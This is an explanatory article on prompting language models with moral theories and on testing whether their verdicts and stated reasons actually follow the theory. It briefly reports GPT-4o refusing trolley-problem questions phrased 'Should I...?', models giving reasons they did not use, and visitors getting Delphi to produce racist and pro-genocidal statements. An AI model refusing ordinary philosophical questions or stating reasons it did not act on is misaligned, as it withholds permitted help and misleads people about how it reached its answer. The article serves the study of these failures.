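# Prompting AI systems with utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, and how faithfully they follow the theory

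## Moral theories as instructions to a machine

Prompting an AI system with a moral theory means telling it, usually in a sentence or two of ordinary English, to judge or act as a utilitarian, a deontologist or a virtue ethicist would. Researchers do this to see how a system's moral judgements change with the theory, and developers do it to try to steer a product's advice. Each theory has rival versions and disputed cases, so a system given only the theory's name has to settle which version to follow and how to apply it.

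### What makes an act right

A normative theory is a general account of what people ought to do, or how they ought to live, and why. It differs from a description of what people approve of. A survey can show that most people in a country condemn promise-breaking, but deciding whether promise-breaking is wrong, and why, requires a normative theory.

The entry *Virtue Ethics* (2003) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces the three main approaches to ethics with the example of a person who obviously needs help. A utilitarian thinks helping is right because it maximises well-being, a deontologist because it follows a rule such as "treat others as you would wish to be treated", and a virtue ethicist because it is charitable. All three would help, so an onlooker who saw only the act could not tell which theory the helper held.

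Utilitarianism is a form of consequentialism, the family of views that judge morality by results, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism*. The simplest version of utilitarianism, act utilitarianism, holds that the right act is the available one that produces the most total well-being minus suffering, with everyone affected counting equally. Utilitarians disagree about whether well-being consists of pleasure, satisfied desires or something else, but they agree that only consequences count directly. On the classic view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, breaking a promise is wrong because of its future effects on other people, and the fact that someone promised doesn't matter in itself.

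For a deontologist, an act is right when it conforms to a moral norm, and some acts are forbidden however much good they would do. In the usual illustration, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) calls Transplant, five people will die unless they get new organs, and their surgeon could save them all by killing a healthy patient and using that patient's organs. If the killing's only effects are one death and five rescues, a consequentialist has to say that the surgeon must kill the healthy patient, while a deontologist says that the killing is forbidden. In the most familiar versions of deontology, the prohibition holds even when one killing would prevent several others, because each agent's duty is to obey the norm, not to maximise obedience to it. Deontologists also hold that people may often pursue their own projects even when they could do more good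 elsewhere.

Virtue ethicists start from character. A virtue such as honesty is a settled disposition to notice, feel and choose in certain ways, and above all to treat certain things as reasons. A trader who deals fairly for fear of being caught acts as an honest person would, but isn't honest. Full virtue also requires practical wisdom, the understanding that lets a mature adult see which features of a situation matter and act well on good intentions. Virtue ethicists disagree about how to define right action. Linda Zagzebski defines a wrong act as one that a practically wise person would characteristically not do. Christine Swanton starts from the aim of each virtue, and on one version of that view an act is right only if it is the best available, judged by all the virtues it involves. Others would drop the notion of "right action" altogether. Many of those who revived virtue ethics also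 doubted that anyone could write a moral code that a person without virtue could apply correctly. That doubt bears on any attempt to give a machine ethics as an instruction.

### The machines and how people instruct them

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. Further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions and carries out requests. The easiest way to direct the assistant is with a system prompt, which is text that a developer puts before the user's messages to govern the whole conversation. A system prompt often assigns the model a persona, a character to speak and act as, such as a patient tutor or a strict Kantian.

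In fine-tuning, a developer trains an existing model further on chosen examples or rewards. Unlike prompting, this changes the numbers inside the network, so it can change the model's answers even when no prompt mentions ethics.

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a thinking trace, before giving a final answer. Researchers read these traces for signs of how a model reached its verdict, but a trace may not show what produced the answer. Since an experiment can yield thousands of answers, researchers often grade them with a model judge, a language model that scores another model's output against a written standard.

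### Theory from above, judgements from below

People were trying to put moral theories into machines well before they could prompt AI systems with them. The field became known as machine ethics. *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots* (Wallach, 2007) describes its basic division between top-down and bottom-up systems, which Wallach had worked out with the philosopher Colin Allen and others. A top-down system evaluates every course of action according to a theory, such as utilitarianism, the golden rule or the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's fiction. A bottom-up system starts without a theory and learns from experience, examples or simulated evolution to behave in ways that people find morally praiseworthy.

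Wallach saw problems with both top-down and bottom-up design. Top-down designers must get the machine to calculate consequences, settle conflicts between rules and stop deliberating at some point, and the machine needs adequate information and some knowledge of human motives before it can begin. In bottom-up design, learning is slow and designers have no clear way to specify its goal. A utilitarian formula or a list of duties seems to suit top-down design, but Wallach treated the cultivation of virtue as a bottom-up method because Aristotle stressed learning from experience.

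The purest top-down example is Jeremy, a program that computes the verdicts of Jeremy Bentham's version of utilitarianism. The project website Machine Ethics dates it to a 2004 workshop. Its makers, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), explain in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* that they chose hedonistic act utilitarianism because Bentham had already presented it as a kind of moral arithmetic. On this theory, the right act is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure. Anderson and Anderson (2011), in *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics*, still called the theory "ideally suited to the task".

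A user of Jeremy described an action and named a person it would affect. The user then chose one of five grades for that person's experience, from very pleasurable to very displeasurable, and one of three grades for its likelihood. Jeremy converted the experience grade to 2, 1, 0, −1 or −2 and the likelihood grade to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. The user repeated this for every person and every action. For each action, the program multiplied each person's two numbers and added up the products. It then displayed the action with the highest total, or several if they tied.

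In an invented example using Jeremy's arithmetic, a user is deciding whether to hold a loud party. Three friends would very likely find it somewhat pleasurable, which gives 3 × 1 × 0.8 = 2.4. A neighbour would very likely find it very displeasurable, which gives −2 × 0.8 = −1.6. The party therefore scores 0.8. If cancelling would leave the three friends somewhat displeased, with middling likelihood, and the neighbour unaffected, it scores 3 × −1 × 0.5 = −1.5, and Jeremy recommends the party. The party's score would be the same whether the neighbour faced a sleepless night or a medical emergency, because Jeremy's input screen allows nothing below −2, a limit that Bentham's theory doesn't have.

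Even here, where the program follows its formula without exception, someone had to turn the theory into a form that a machine could use, and part of the theory was lost. The user also did much of the moral reasoning by deciding which actions were worth comparing, whom they would affect, how badly, and with what probability. Anderson and colleagues concluded that machines can follow the theory at least as well as human beings, "given the same data" that humans would need, which is an important condition because the user had to supply that data.

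Anderson and colleagues had their own, different reason for moving on from act utilitarianism. They wanted a theory to be consistent, complete, practical and in agreement with the intuitions of expert ethicists, and they thought act utilitarianism failed the last test because it can permit killing one person to save five. They turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who listed seven duties, including keeping promises and avoiding harm, each of which holds unless a stronger one outweighs it. Ross left the weighing to intuition, but Anderson and colleagues proposed to specify the duties in advance and learn their relative weight from cases. They built MedEthEx, which advises health workers on whether to accept a competent adult patient's refusal of a recommended treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. The decision involved three duties, whose strengths could combine in 18 ways. From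 ethicists' verdicts on four of these combinations, the program derived a principle that covered the other 14.

Delphi took a much more bottom-up approach. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) started with a language model that already did well at common-sense questions and fine-tuned it on 1.7 million moral judgements about everyday situations. The judgements came from paid online workers in the United States, most of them white and educated. The researchers didn't build in a moral theory because, they argued, machines had proved bad at applying abstract rules to messy situations, and researchers who choose the rules impose more of their own values than those who collect other people's judgements.

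Delphi takes a short description and returns a short judgement. It judged killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. On examples not seen in training, its verdicts matched the crowd workers' 92.8% of the time. That figure measures agreement with a particular crowd, which is all Delphi was built to predict, so there is little reason to ask whether it follows a moral theory. Both a utilitarian who compared the two lives and a deontologist who thinks people may defend the innocent could accept its verdict on saving the child.

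A system without a principle can also make errors that a principle would rule out. After the Allen Institute for AI put Delphi on a public website in October 2021, visitors soon got it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal statements. The Carnegie Council reports that Delphi rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's own children as reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million as okay, and only $15 billion as wasteful. The institute added a disclaimer within days. Jiang and colleagues themselves report pervasive biases and cultural insensitivity in Delphi, and conclude that crowd judgements need some top-down constraint.

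### The theory as a word in a prompt

Language models that follow instructions removed much of the old obstacle to top-down ethics, because nobody has to program the theory or ask the user for numbers any more. *Rethinking Machine Ethics* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) presented its method as a return to the top-down approach, and it encodes each theory in about a line of English. The prompt gives a scenario, tells the model to think step by step, asks for a brief analysis in the light of a theory, and ends by asking whether the scenario is in line with morality, with 0 for yes and 1 for no.

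In one of their scenarios, someone expects a roommate to pay a share of the internet bill even though she was not around to use it. The model's answer under the deontological instruction was that this is acceptable because common costs are a shared responsibility. Its answer under the utilitarian instruction was that this is wrong because paying might not be very pleasant for the roommate.

This is strange reasoning for a utilitarian, because if the roommate does not pay, somebody else pays more, and that person's displeasure counts just as much. The prompt is at least partly at fault. It told the model to "analyze the pleasantness of the action result to the person in the scenario", and the model roughly followed that instruction. But the instruction was not utilitarian, since it considered one person's pleasantness instead of the sum over everyone affected. Jeremy, though crude, did compute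 that sum.

A better instruction would still leave nearly everything to the model. It has to work out who is affected and how much, or which duties apply, or what an honest person would notice, and it relies on its training to do so. The training text includes moral philosophy, but also a vast amount of ordinary moral talk that belongs to no theory, and developers then train the model further towards answers they consider acceptable. A model can therefore write fluently about aggregate welfare or the categorical imperative even when its verdict doesn't come from the theory.

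Most research to date could not detect this. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one test the model's verdicts. Only 33 also ask for a justification, and only 13 examine whether a prompt or some similar means can shift the model's moral outlook, as an instruction to be a utilitarian is meant to do.

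Suppose a researcher tells a model to reason as an act utilitarian and presents the Transplant case. The model replies that the surgeon must not kill the healthy patient, because people would stop trusting hospitals. A utilitarian might well say the same about a real hospital, but the case stipulates that the only results are one death and five rescues, so the reply depends on a consequence that the case excludes. The model may have overlooked the stipulation, or its earlier training against endorsing killing may have fixed the verdict, with the prompt changing only the vocabulary. The reply reads the same either way. To find out whether the model is following the theory or only sounds as if it is, the researcher would have to change the facts of the case and see whether the verdict changes with them.

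## Ways of writing a theory into a prompt

A charity accepts a gift and promises the donor that the money will fund a school library. The director then learns that a clinic could do more good with it. If the charity gave the money to the clinic, the donor would probably never find out. The director asks an AI system what to do.

The case leaves out many details, including how much more good the clinic could do and whether the charity could ask the donor to agree to the change. It also contains no moral theory, so a developer who wants the system to answer as a utilitarian, a deontologist or a virtue ethicist has to put the theory into words, using anything from a single word to several pages. Researchers call this operationalisation, which means turning an abstract theory into something that people can apply and test.

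### Naming the theory

A label prompt only names the theory, as in "you are a utilitarian". This specifies which family of views the model should draw on, but the model still has to work out whether to judge the single decision about the gift or the general practice of honouring donors' wishes, what counts as a benefit, and how much benefit the library and the clinic would bring. "You are a deontologist" specifies even less, since Kant and Ross were both deontologists but disagreed about whether one duty can give way to another.

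Naming a theory in the prompt does change how models reason. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Xu and Sun, 2026) is mainly about editing a model's internal activity, but it also compares prompts. Xu and Sun gave three small open-weight models moral dilemmas and asked for a decision with reasons. They made the request neutrally, then under a named theory, either Kantian deontology or act utilitarianism, with and without a paragraph defining it. A model judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 on how far it applied each theory. In all three models, naming a theory raised its score and lowered the other's, whether or not the prompt included the definition. The rise and the fall added up to between 0.75 and 1 point.

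So a name alone was enough to move a model between Kant's ethics and act utilitarianism. But those two theories are easy to tell apart, and their names are more specific than "deontologist" or "utilitarian". The result doesn't show that a name alone can make a model follow one version of utilitarianism rather than another.

Using a theory's name in a prompt may also call up stock phrases instead of reasoning. A model might simply match "utilitarian" to "maximize welfare", for example. *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), which looks for moral theories in models' internal activity, keeps the theories' names out of its prompts for this reason. The precaution is sensible, but the worry behind it is a reason for a design choice, not an experimental finding.

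In *Ethics Training Agents*, Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026) built an online discussion in which three students and three AI participants talk through the ethics of a new product. The AI participants all ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and were meant to represent care ethics, deontological ethics and pragmatic ethics. In pilot sessions, bare instructions such as "adopt a deontological perspective" often produced underspecified answers in complex or vague language.

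The researchers wrote personas instead. Each had an age, a gender, a university subject, a writing style, a short ethical background and a set of values to prioritize. The deontologist was Hoon Park, a philosophy student with a background in political science who stresses duties and principles and often brings up worst-case scenarios. To check the personas, the team listed three ideas that each one should raise at every stage, and ran simulated discussions to see whether it did. They started the main study only after pilot participants reported that the personas represented their perspectives consistently.

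Seo and colleagues didn't measure how much the personas improved on the bare instructions, and some of what they added has little to do with the theory. Worst-case scenarios, for example, are outcomes, which a deontologist has no special reason to dwell on. In one published discussion, about a contact lens that records what its wearer sees, Hoon Park first proposed using feedback from users to improve the lens's automatic summaries, a specific suggestion that an engineer with no moral theory could have made. A later proposal, to define clearly who may access a user's data, is closer to a deontologist's concern with rights. In the main study, 45 students rated the AI participants between 2.3 and 2.4 out of 4 for the diversity of their ideas, and rated one another 3.1. If the charity's director consulted Hoon Park, the persona would affect how the AI spoke and some of what it paid attention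 to, but wouldn't explain what a promise to a donor requires.

### One sentence of theory

A one-line prompt adds a sentence stating what the theory is supposed to hold. In *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models*, Huang, Pi and Mougan (2024) wrote one for each of the three theories before giving models a questionnaire about moral attitudes. The utilitarian prompt describes an assistant who believes that "optimal actions produce greatest good for the greatest number of people", and the deontological prompt describes one who believes that an action's rightness depends on "how well it follows norms". The virtue ethics prompt says "You try to take actions that a virtuous person would take."

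The utilitarian sentence directs the charity's adviser to benefits and the number of people who receive them. The deontological sentence directs the adviser to norms without specifying which ones, so these could include keeping promises, helping the sick or obeying the charity's own rules. The virtue ethics sentence names no virtue, so the model could start from honesty towards the donor or compassion for the patients.

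A few extra words in a prompt can push the model further than the theory does. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, wrote short modules for the system prompts of AI agents that had to choose between compliant and harmful actions. None of the modules names its theory. The utilitarian module tells the agent to maximise overall utility and prefer the greatest net benefit, "even if this requires flexibility in rule enforcement". The deontological module tells it to "strictly adhere to established rules, policies, and procedures, regardless of outcomes", and that "deviations for expediency are not permitted". The virtue module lists "loyalty, reliability, and obedience" as core virtues and tells the agent to keep the trust of its "service object", the party it serves.

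The utilitarian module suggests to the charity's adviser from the start that the rules about gifts may be flexible. Utilitarianism itself doesn't suggest this, because whether flexible enforcement does more good than strict enforcement depends on the consequences. Under the deontological module, if the charity's written policy allows the director to redirect gifts, it is unclear whether the promise to the donor counts as an "established rule". The virtue module directs the adviser's loyalty to the charity it works for rather than to the donor who received the promise.

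### A paragraph of definition

A definition prompt names one version of a theory and defines it. *MoReBench* (2025), a collection of moral dilemmas for testing how models reason, defines five theories, including Benthamite act utilitarianism, Kantian deontology and Aristotelian virtue ethics. Its prompt contains an instruction to give reasoning and a decision "based on" the named theory, followed by the definition and the case.

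The utilitarian paragraph specifies some details that a label leaves out. It applies the principle of utility "directly to individual decisions", so the model should judge this gift and not the general practice of honouring donors' wishes. It gives everyone's interests the same weight "regardless of personal ties or social status", so the donor's interests count as much as a pupil's or a patient's.

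The paragraph named after Bentham doesn't settle what well-being is. Bentham counted only pleasure and pain, but the paragraph also includes "the satisfaction of preferences, the fulfillment of needs, or other measures of benefit". The definition matters in the charity example. If well-being consists of satisfied preferences, the donor's wish for a library may count even if the donor never learns where the money went. If it consists of pleasure, breaking the promise doesn't harm a donor who never finds out.

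According to the Kantian paragraph, it is wrong to act on a principle that the agent "cannot consistently decide everyone should act on", and people must never treat others as mere means. The model still has to put the director's principle into words, and the result may depend on whether it writes "move gifts to where they do most good" or "break a promise when nobody is likely to notice". The paragraph also lists duties to obey the law and respect rights, to improve oneself, and to promote other people's happiness. It doesn't rank these duties, and the list contains support for both the library and the clinic.

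The Aristotelian paragraph describes virtue and practical wisdom at some length, but its advice for making decisions is to ask what "a truly virtuous person would do in the circumstances". Huang and colleagues gave almost word for word the same instruction in one line. The full paragraph gives a model a much fuller picture of the virtuous person, but hardly any more guidance about the gift.

### Steps and solved cases

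A procedure prompt lists the steps of reasoning that a theory requires. *MoReBench*'s utilitarian definition is partly a procedure, because it directs the reader to "identify the possible actions available to you, estimate the likely effects of each" and choose the best. A fuller version for the charity might run as follows:

1. List the options, including splitting the money and asking the donor to agree to a change.
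2. List everyone whom each option would affect.
3. Estimate how much each person would gain or lose, and how likely that is.
4. Add up the results for each option and compare the totals.

Jeremy, the early program that computed Bentham's arithmetic, worked in much the same way, but its user supplied the options, the people and the grades. Here the model has to supply them. Written steps make it easier for a reader to notice that the model has left out the donor or skipped an option, but they don't provide missing facts, such as how many patients the clinic would treat.

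Some lists of steps would fit any theory. One prompt in *ProMoral-Bench* (2026), which compares ways of prompting models on moral questions, tells the model to "assume you are the Actor who believes in Care Ethics". It adds a line about empathy, relationships and responsibility, and asks the model to analyse the scenario from that perspective, check the result against its initial choice and summarise its reasoning. A developer could replace care ethics with Kant and keep every step. The steps organise the answer, but they don't explain how a believer in the theory gets from its values to a verdict. People who doubt that anyone could apply a moral code correctly without virtue would expect any list of steps for virtue ethics to have the same problem.

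Developers can also put worked examples in the prompt, which are cases already solved in the required way. Suppose the prompt describes a utilitarian who promised to attend a friend's wedding but missed it to drive an injured stranger to hospital. The example shows the model how to lay out an answer, how much detail to give and what the verdict is in that one case, but the model has to infer the reason for the verdict. It could infer that the larger benefit won, that medical needs always come first or that promises carry no weight, and these lessons could lead to different reasoning in other cases. A second example, in which a utilitarian keeps a promise because breaking it would do more harm, would rule out some of these lessons.

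MedEthEx, the program that learned to weigh medical duties, also generalised from a few solved cases. But it had only 18 combinations of duties to cover, and nobody can list every combination that could arise when people ask an assistant for advice.

### Constitutions

A constitution is a longer set of principles, which developers can place in a prompt or use to produce training data. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) used four constitutions to fine-tune small models. One is consequentialist, one is Kantian, one is based on Aristotle's account of virtue, and one is for an AI that accepts human authority over its goals.

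The extra length gives a developer room to say how principles apply in different areas of life and what to do when they conflict, but a long text can still be less definite than a short one. Del Pinal and colleagues summarise their consequentialist constitution as judging "possible actions, rules, motives, and practices" by their consequences, whereas *MoReBench*'s single paragraph confines the model to the decision in front of it. Under the broader formula, one model might assess whether this gift would do more good at the clinic, while another assessed whether charities do more good in the long run by always honouring donors' conditions, and both could be following the text.

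The choice of example virtues matters too. Del Pinal and colleagues mention honesty, truth, temperance and justice in their summary of the virtue constitution. *MoReBench* mentions courage, compassion, honesty and justice, and Wang and colleagues mention loyalty, reliability and obedience. In the charity case, compassion brings to mind the patients, honesty brings to mind the donor, and obedience brings to mind the director.

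### Ranking values instead of naming a theory

Rao, Khandelwal and colleagues (2023) proposed an early alternative to prompting with a moral theory. In *Ethical Reasoning over Moral Alignment*, they argued that each application should state its own "ethical policy" in the prompt, and that developers should not train one moral outlook into a general-purpose model. They defined a policy as a ranking of moral principles that may leave some pairs unranked (a partial order).

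Policies come in three levels of detail. In one of the study's dilemmas, Monica has done most of the work on a research paper, and her friend Aisha, who fell ill during the project, asks to be listed as first author. A Level 2 policy, the most abstract kind, might be "loyalty over objective impartiality". A Level 1 policy specifies where each value applies, as in "loyalty towards a friend over professional impartiality". A Level 0 policy includes the details of the case, as in "loyalty towards her friend Aisha over objectivity towards scientific norms of publishing".

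The experimental prompt introduced the policy as "the moral principle you need to strictly adhere to" and offered three answers: she should, she shouldn't, or can't decide. "Can't decide" was for policies too vague to settle the case. None of the theory prompts by Huang, Wang or *MoReBench* explicitly offers that option, though a theory's name can easily be too vague as well.

In the charity example, a Level 2 policy might rank keeping one's word above helping others. A Level 1 policy would rank promises to donors above the needs of patients. A Level 0 policy would rank this particular promise above this particular clinic, so the model would need to do little more than read the instruction.

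GPT-4, the strongest model in the 2023 study, gave the expected answer 93% of the time across four dilemmas and 72 policies. The task was not easy for people, since five annotators each agreed with the expected answers in only 45 to 51 of the 72 cases. Most models did about 15% worse on Level 2 policies. Because every policy had a definite expected answer, the experiment could not show whether a model would choose "can't decide" when it should.

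A ranking also differs from a theory in that it shows which value wins, but not why, or how much good the clinic would have to do before the order changed. Not all the rankings match the theories under which Rao and colleagues filed them. One policy for Monica that they list as consequentialist reads "Gain should be proportionate to the work and effort that has been put in". That is a principle about what people deserve, and following it could easily make the overall results worse.

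### Being, applying and reporting

The words around the theory also determine the task, however long the description of the theory is. "Be a utilitarian", "apply utilitarianism to this case" and "say what a utilitarian would say" are different instructions, but prompts often mix them.

An instruction to be a utilitarian, such as "You are a utilitarian AI assistant" from Huang and colleagues, covers everything the assistant does, including the advice it gives. Because advice has its own consequences, a utilitarian assistant would have to consider whether the director might treat its answer as permission to break other promises. Its reply to the director could therefore differ from its judgement about the gift.

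Some prompts tell the model only to apply a theory to one case and give the theory's verdict. *MoReBench* uses a prompt of this kind, and one template in *Where Paths Split* (2026) has the model assess a narrator's behaviour "From a [Specific ethical framework] perspective". A model can do this without adopting the theory, as a student can in an exam, and its answer is right or wrong by that theory's standard.

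Asking what a utilitarian would say about the charity is asking for a fact about people. Utilitarians disagree and sometimes reason badly, so an accurate reply might be that they would be divided, or that many would give an answer their theory doesn't support.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) uses a prompt that combines a role with an instruction to apply the theory. It begins "You are a scholar of moral philosophy specializing in" the chosen theory, then tells the model to resolve a dilemma "strictly through the framework". But a scholar who specialises in Kant may be one of his critics. The prompt also lists the competing values in each dilemma. In the charity's case, it would point out the conflict between the promise and the patients, although virtue ethicists consider noticing such conflicts a large part of practical wisdom.

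The virtue prompt by Huang and colleagues contains a similar mixture. It makes the assistant a virtue ethicist, who holds a theory about virtue, and then instructs it to act as a virtuous person would. A virtuous person may never have heard of the theory, and would probably think about the donor and the patients without thinking about virtue.

These differences affect what a test can show. A model might refuse to be a utilitarian because its developers trained it not to adopt certain outlooks, yet still work out correctly what act utilitarianism implies for the charity. A researcher who tried only the first instruction could easily mistake that refusal for a failure to understand the theory.

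## What it means for a model to follow a theory

To test whether a model follows a theory, a researcher has to work out what the theory implies in each test case and compare that with the model's answer. *What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List, 2017) makes this comparison precise by providing a formal way to write down moral theories. A "rightness function" takes a situation with some available options and returns the permissible ones. It may return one option, several, or none, in which case the agent faces a moral dilemma. A "reasons structure" explains these verdicts by specifying which properties of the options matter and which sets of properties outweigh which others.

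Suppose the charity that promised a donor a school library would produce 10 units of welfare by building it and 15 by funding a clinic instead, counting every effect on everyone, including any harm from the broken promise. For an act utilitarian, total welfare is the only property that matters and more outweighs less, so only the clinic is permissible. Under strict promise-keeping, a deliberately simple deontological theory, it is always wrong to break a promise unless the person who received it agrees, so only the library is permissible, regardless of the welfare totals.

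A version of a theory is therefore a function that takes a description of a case and returns a verdict and the grounds for it. A prompted model is also a function. It takes the same description and returns an answer, in which the researcher identifies a verdict and the model's stated grounds. Changing the prompt changes the model's function but not the theory's. Because a model can answer the same question differently across runs, a researcher has to ask each question several times and record how often each verdict appears.

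### Verdicts, reasons and structure

Verdict fidelity is the share of test cases in which the model's verdict matches the theory's. A match is exact if the model identifies the same permissible options as the theory. If a theory permits both the library and the clinic, a model that labels the library obligatory has misapplied the theory, even though the library is permissible.

The theory only yields a verdict if the case includes the relevant facts. Without the figures of 15 and 10, or some other information about benefits, act utilitarianism doesn't settle what the charity should do, and the faithful response is to say so or ask for more information. Only three of the 69 evaluation papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed tested whether a model could tell that it needed to know more.

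Reason fidelity means that the model gives the theory's own grounds for its verdict and treats no other ground as decisive. Suppose a researcher prompts a model with strict promise-keeping, and it replies that the charity must fund the library because donors who heard about a broken promise would stop giving. The model has reached the right verdict on the wrong grounds, since the charity's future income doesn't count on this theory and the promise would bind the director even if nobody ever heard about it.

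A model can give the right verdict without following the theory. Dietrich and List point out that two theories can agree about which acts are permissible in every possible case and still disagree about why, so no test of verdicts could show which of the two a model was following. Derek Parfit argued that the best versions of consequentialism, Kantianism and contractualism come close to this kind of agreement. Some philosophers think that little is at stake in the choice between theories that give the same verdicts, and a developer who only cares what a product recommends might agree. But the developer can only test a small number of cases, and a model that recommends keeping promises for the sake of income will probably recommend breaking one when that is profitable.

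A model can also give reasons that it didn't use to reach its verdict. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in 2026, call this the facsimile problem, in which a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. One way to check is to test for structural fidelity, which a model has if its verdict changes between cases exactly when the theory's verdict does. Changing a fact that the theory counts doesn't always change the theory's verdict. If the clinic's benefit fell from 15 units to 12, for example, an act utilitarian would still choose the clinic, so a model following the theory should too.

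### Cases on which theories disagree

Suppose a test contains 100 cases with two options each, and act utilitarianism and strict promise-keeping give the same verdict in 90 of them. A researcher tells a model to follow act utilitarianism, but the model follows strict promise-keeping throughout. Its verdict fidelity is 90% on the whole test and zero on the ten divergence cases, where the two theories give different verdicts.

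A model that follows act utilitarianism but errs at random in one case in ten would also score about 90% on the whole test, and it would score about 90% on the divergence cases. The overall score doesn't distinguish a model that follows its instructions imperfectly from one that ignores them.

Suppose two theories agree on a share *a* of the cases, and a model gets all of those right and follows its prompt in a share *q* of the rest. Its score is *a* + (1 − *a*)*q*. If *a* is 0.9, scores range only from 90% for a model that ignores the prompt to 100% for one that follows it perfectly. Ten cases where the theories disagree are also too few to be reliable, since a model that guessed would get at least eight of them right about one time in twenty. A researcher should write many such cases and report their results separately.

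The rival to a theory is often the answer the model would have given without the prompt, so the useful cases are those in which that answer differs from the theory's. Del Pinal and colleagues had a similar problem when they asked models fine-tuned on different constitutions whether they agreed with statements typical of virtue ethics. Only one of the four constitutions was about virtue, but the rate of agreement was 72% or higher in twelve of the thirteen sets of results, so agreeing with those statements is weak evidence that a model has learned virtue ethics in particular.

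Researchers can also attribute a verdict to a theory when it has some other cause. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Earlier research had found that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave fewer utilitarian answers to this problem than a model trained to reason at length. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, traced the difference to safety refusals triggered by the wording "Should I...?". When asked whether diverting the trolley was morally permissible, GPT-4o gave utilitarian answers like the other models. A refusal isn't a deontological verdict, and researchers should count it separately. Many deontologists also think it is permissible to divert the trolley, so the "utilitarian" answer doesn't distinguish the theories very well.

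### Changing one fact at a time

A paired test presents the same case twice with one fact changed. The researcher first changes a fact that is relevant under the theory, by enough to alter the verdict, and then one that is irrelevant. The table below gives the correct verdicts for the charity case, assuming that the amounts of welfare stay the same except where the table lists a change.

| Version of the case | Act utilitarianism | Strict promise-keeping |
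|---|---|---|
| Clinic produces 15 units, library 10 | Clinic | Library |
| Clinic produces only 5 units | Library | Library |
| Donor agrees to the change | Clinic | Either |
| Donor has a different name | Clinic | Library |

A model can fail to follow a theory by keeping its verdict when the theory's changes (a missed change) or by changing its verdict when the theory's stays the same (a spurious change). If the clinic's benefit falls to 5 units, a model prompted with act utilitarianism that still recommends the clinic has missed a change. A model prompted with strict promise-keeping should recommend the library whatever the clinic's benefit, so it would make a spurious change if the lower figure affected its verdict.

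A researcher needs to report both error rates. A model that always answered "library" would never make a spurious change, so it would get a perfect score on a test with only irrelevant alterations.

Paired tests can also show whether a model relies on the reasons it gives. The model in the earlier example defended the library by warning that donors would stop giving. To test that reason, the researcher adds that nobody will ever hear about the broken promise. If the model then recommends the clinic, its verdict depended on the charity's income, and it wasn't following strict promise-keeping. If it still recommends the library, its verdict didn't depend on the warning about donors.

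Both kinds of error occur in models that haven't been told to follow a theory. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed the meaning of 30 short descriptions of good and bad behaviour by altering a few words, or sometimes a single letter. By the standard of common sense, GPT-4o-mini, a small model, missed some of these changes. People gave an average rating of −2.94 to someone who cut off an elder's beard "to shame him", and 0.48 to someone who did it "to shave him". The model gave −3.9 and −3.82. It also still condemned a person who shut the lift door on an elderly neighbour after the researchers had replaced the neighbour with an elderly mosquito.

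Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, tested whether irrelevant material changes models' moral choices. Before each choice they inserted a short story or picture that had no bearing on it, such as a description of an earlier encounter with a foul smell. Some of the choices were easy, like whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, but unpleasant stories still lowered one small Llama model's probability of choosing the action that followed a basic moral rule by more than 30% on average. Larger models may be less affected, since the stories had no statistically significant effect on GPT-4.1 in a separate set of everyday judgements.

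These experiments rely on a common-sense view of what is morally relevant, but a test of fidelity has to use the theory's view. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) used a language model to alter "exactly ONE morally irrelevant detail" in each dilemma, such as the weather or the time of day, and told it not to change relationships, intentions or outcomes. That precaution makes sense for testing whether a model's judgements are stable in general. Under act utilitarianism, however, intentions and relationships are irrelevant unless they affect someone's welfare. Changing them while holding welfare fixed is one of the best tests of whether a model follows act utilitarianism, because people relying on common sense would expect the verdict to change.

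Moral philosophers have long used paired cases. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown, 2020) describes a famous pair by James Rachels. One man drowns his innocent cousin. Another sets out to do the same, finds his cousin already drowning, and does nothing to save him. Rachels thought the two men equally bad, and concluded that the bare difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter in euthanasia either. Shelly Kagan objected that such arguments assume each factor adds the same amount to the moral total wherever it appears, but a factor might make no difference in one case and a large difference in another.

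Kagan's objection limits what a researcher can infer from a single pair, but it doesn't affect the scoring, which depends only on whether the model's verdict changed when the theory's did. Jonathan Dancy, for example, holds that an act's illegality usually counts against it but can count in its favour, as when someone breaks an unjust law in protest. A model following Dancy's view should treat illegality differently in different cases. A researcher would therefore learn very little from one pair, and needs to test each relevant fact in several settings.

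### Rewording and acting

To follow a theory, a model must also give the same verdict on the same grounds when a case is reworded but the facts and the question stay the same. Models often fail to do this. *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) found contradiction rates as high as 78% between answers given under the same theory. Consistency doesn't guarantee that a model is following the theory, since a model that ignores every prompt could be perfectly consistent.

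Researchers have to make sure that the two wordings are equivalent. "Should I fund the clinic?" and "Is it permissible to fund the clinic?" have different correct answers if the theory permits both funding it and not funding it, so a model that says no to the first and yes to the second may be consistent.

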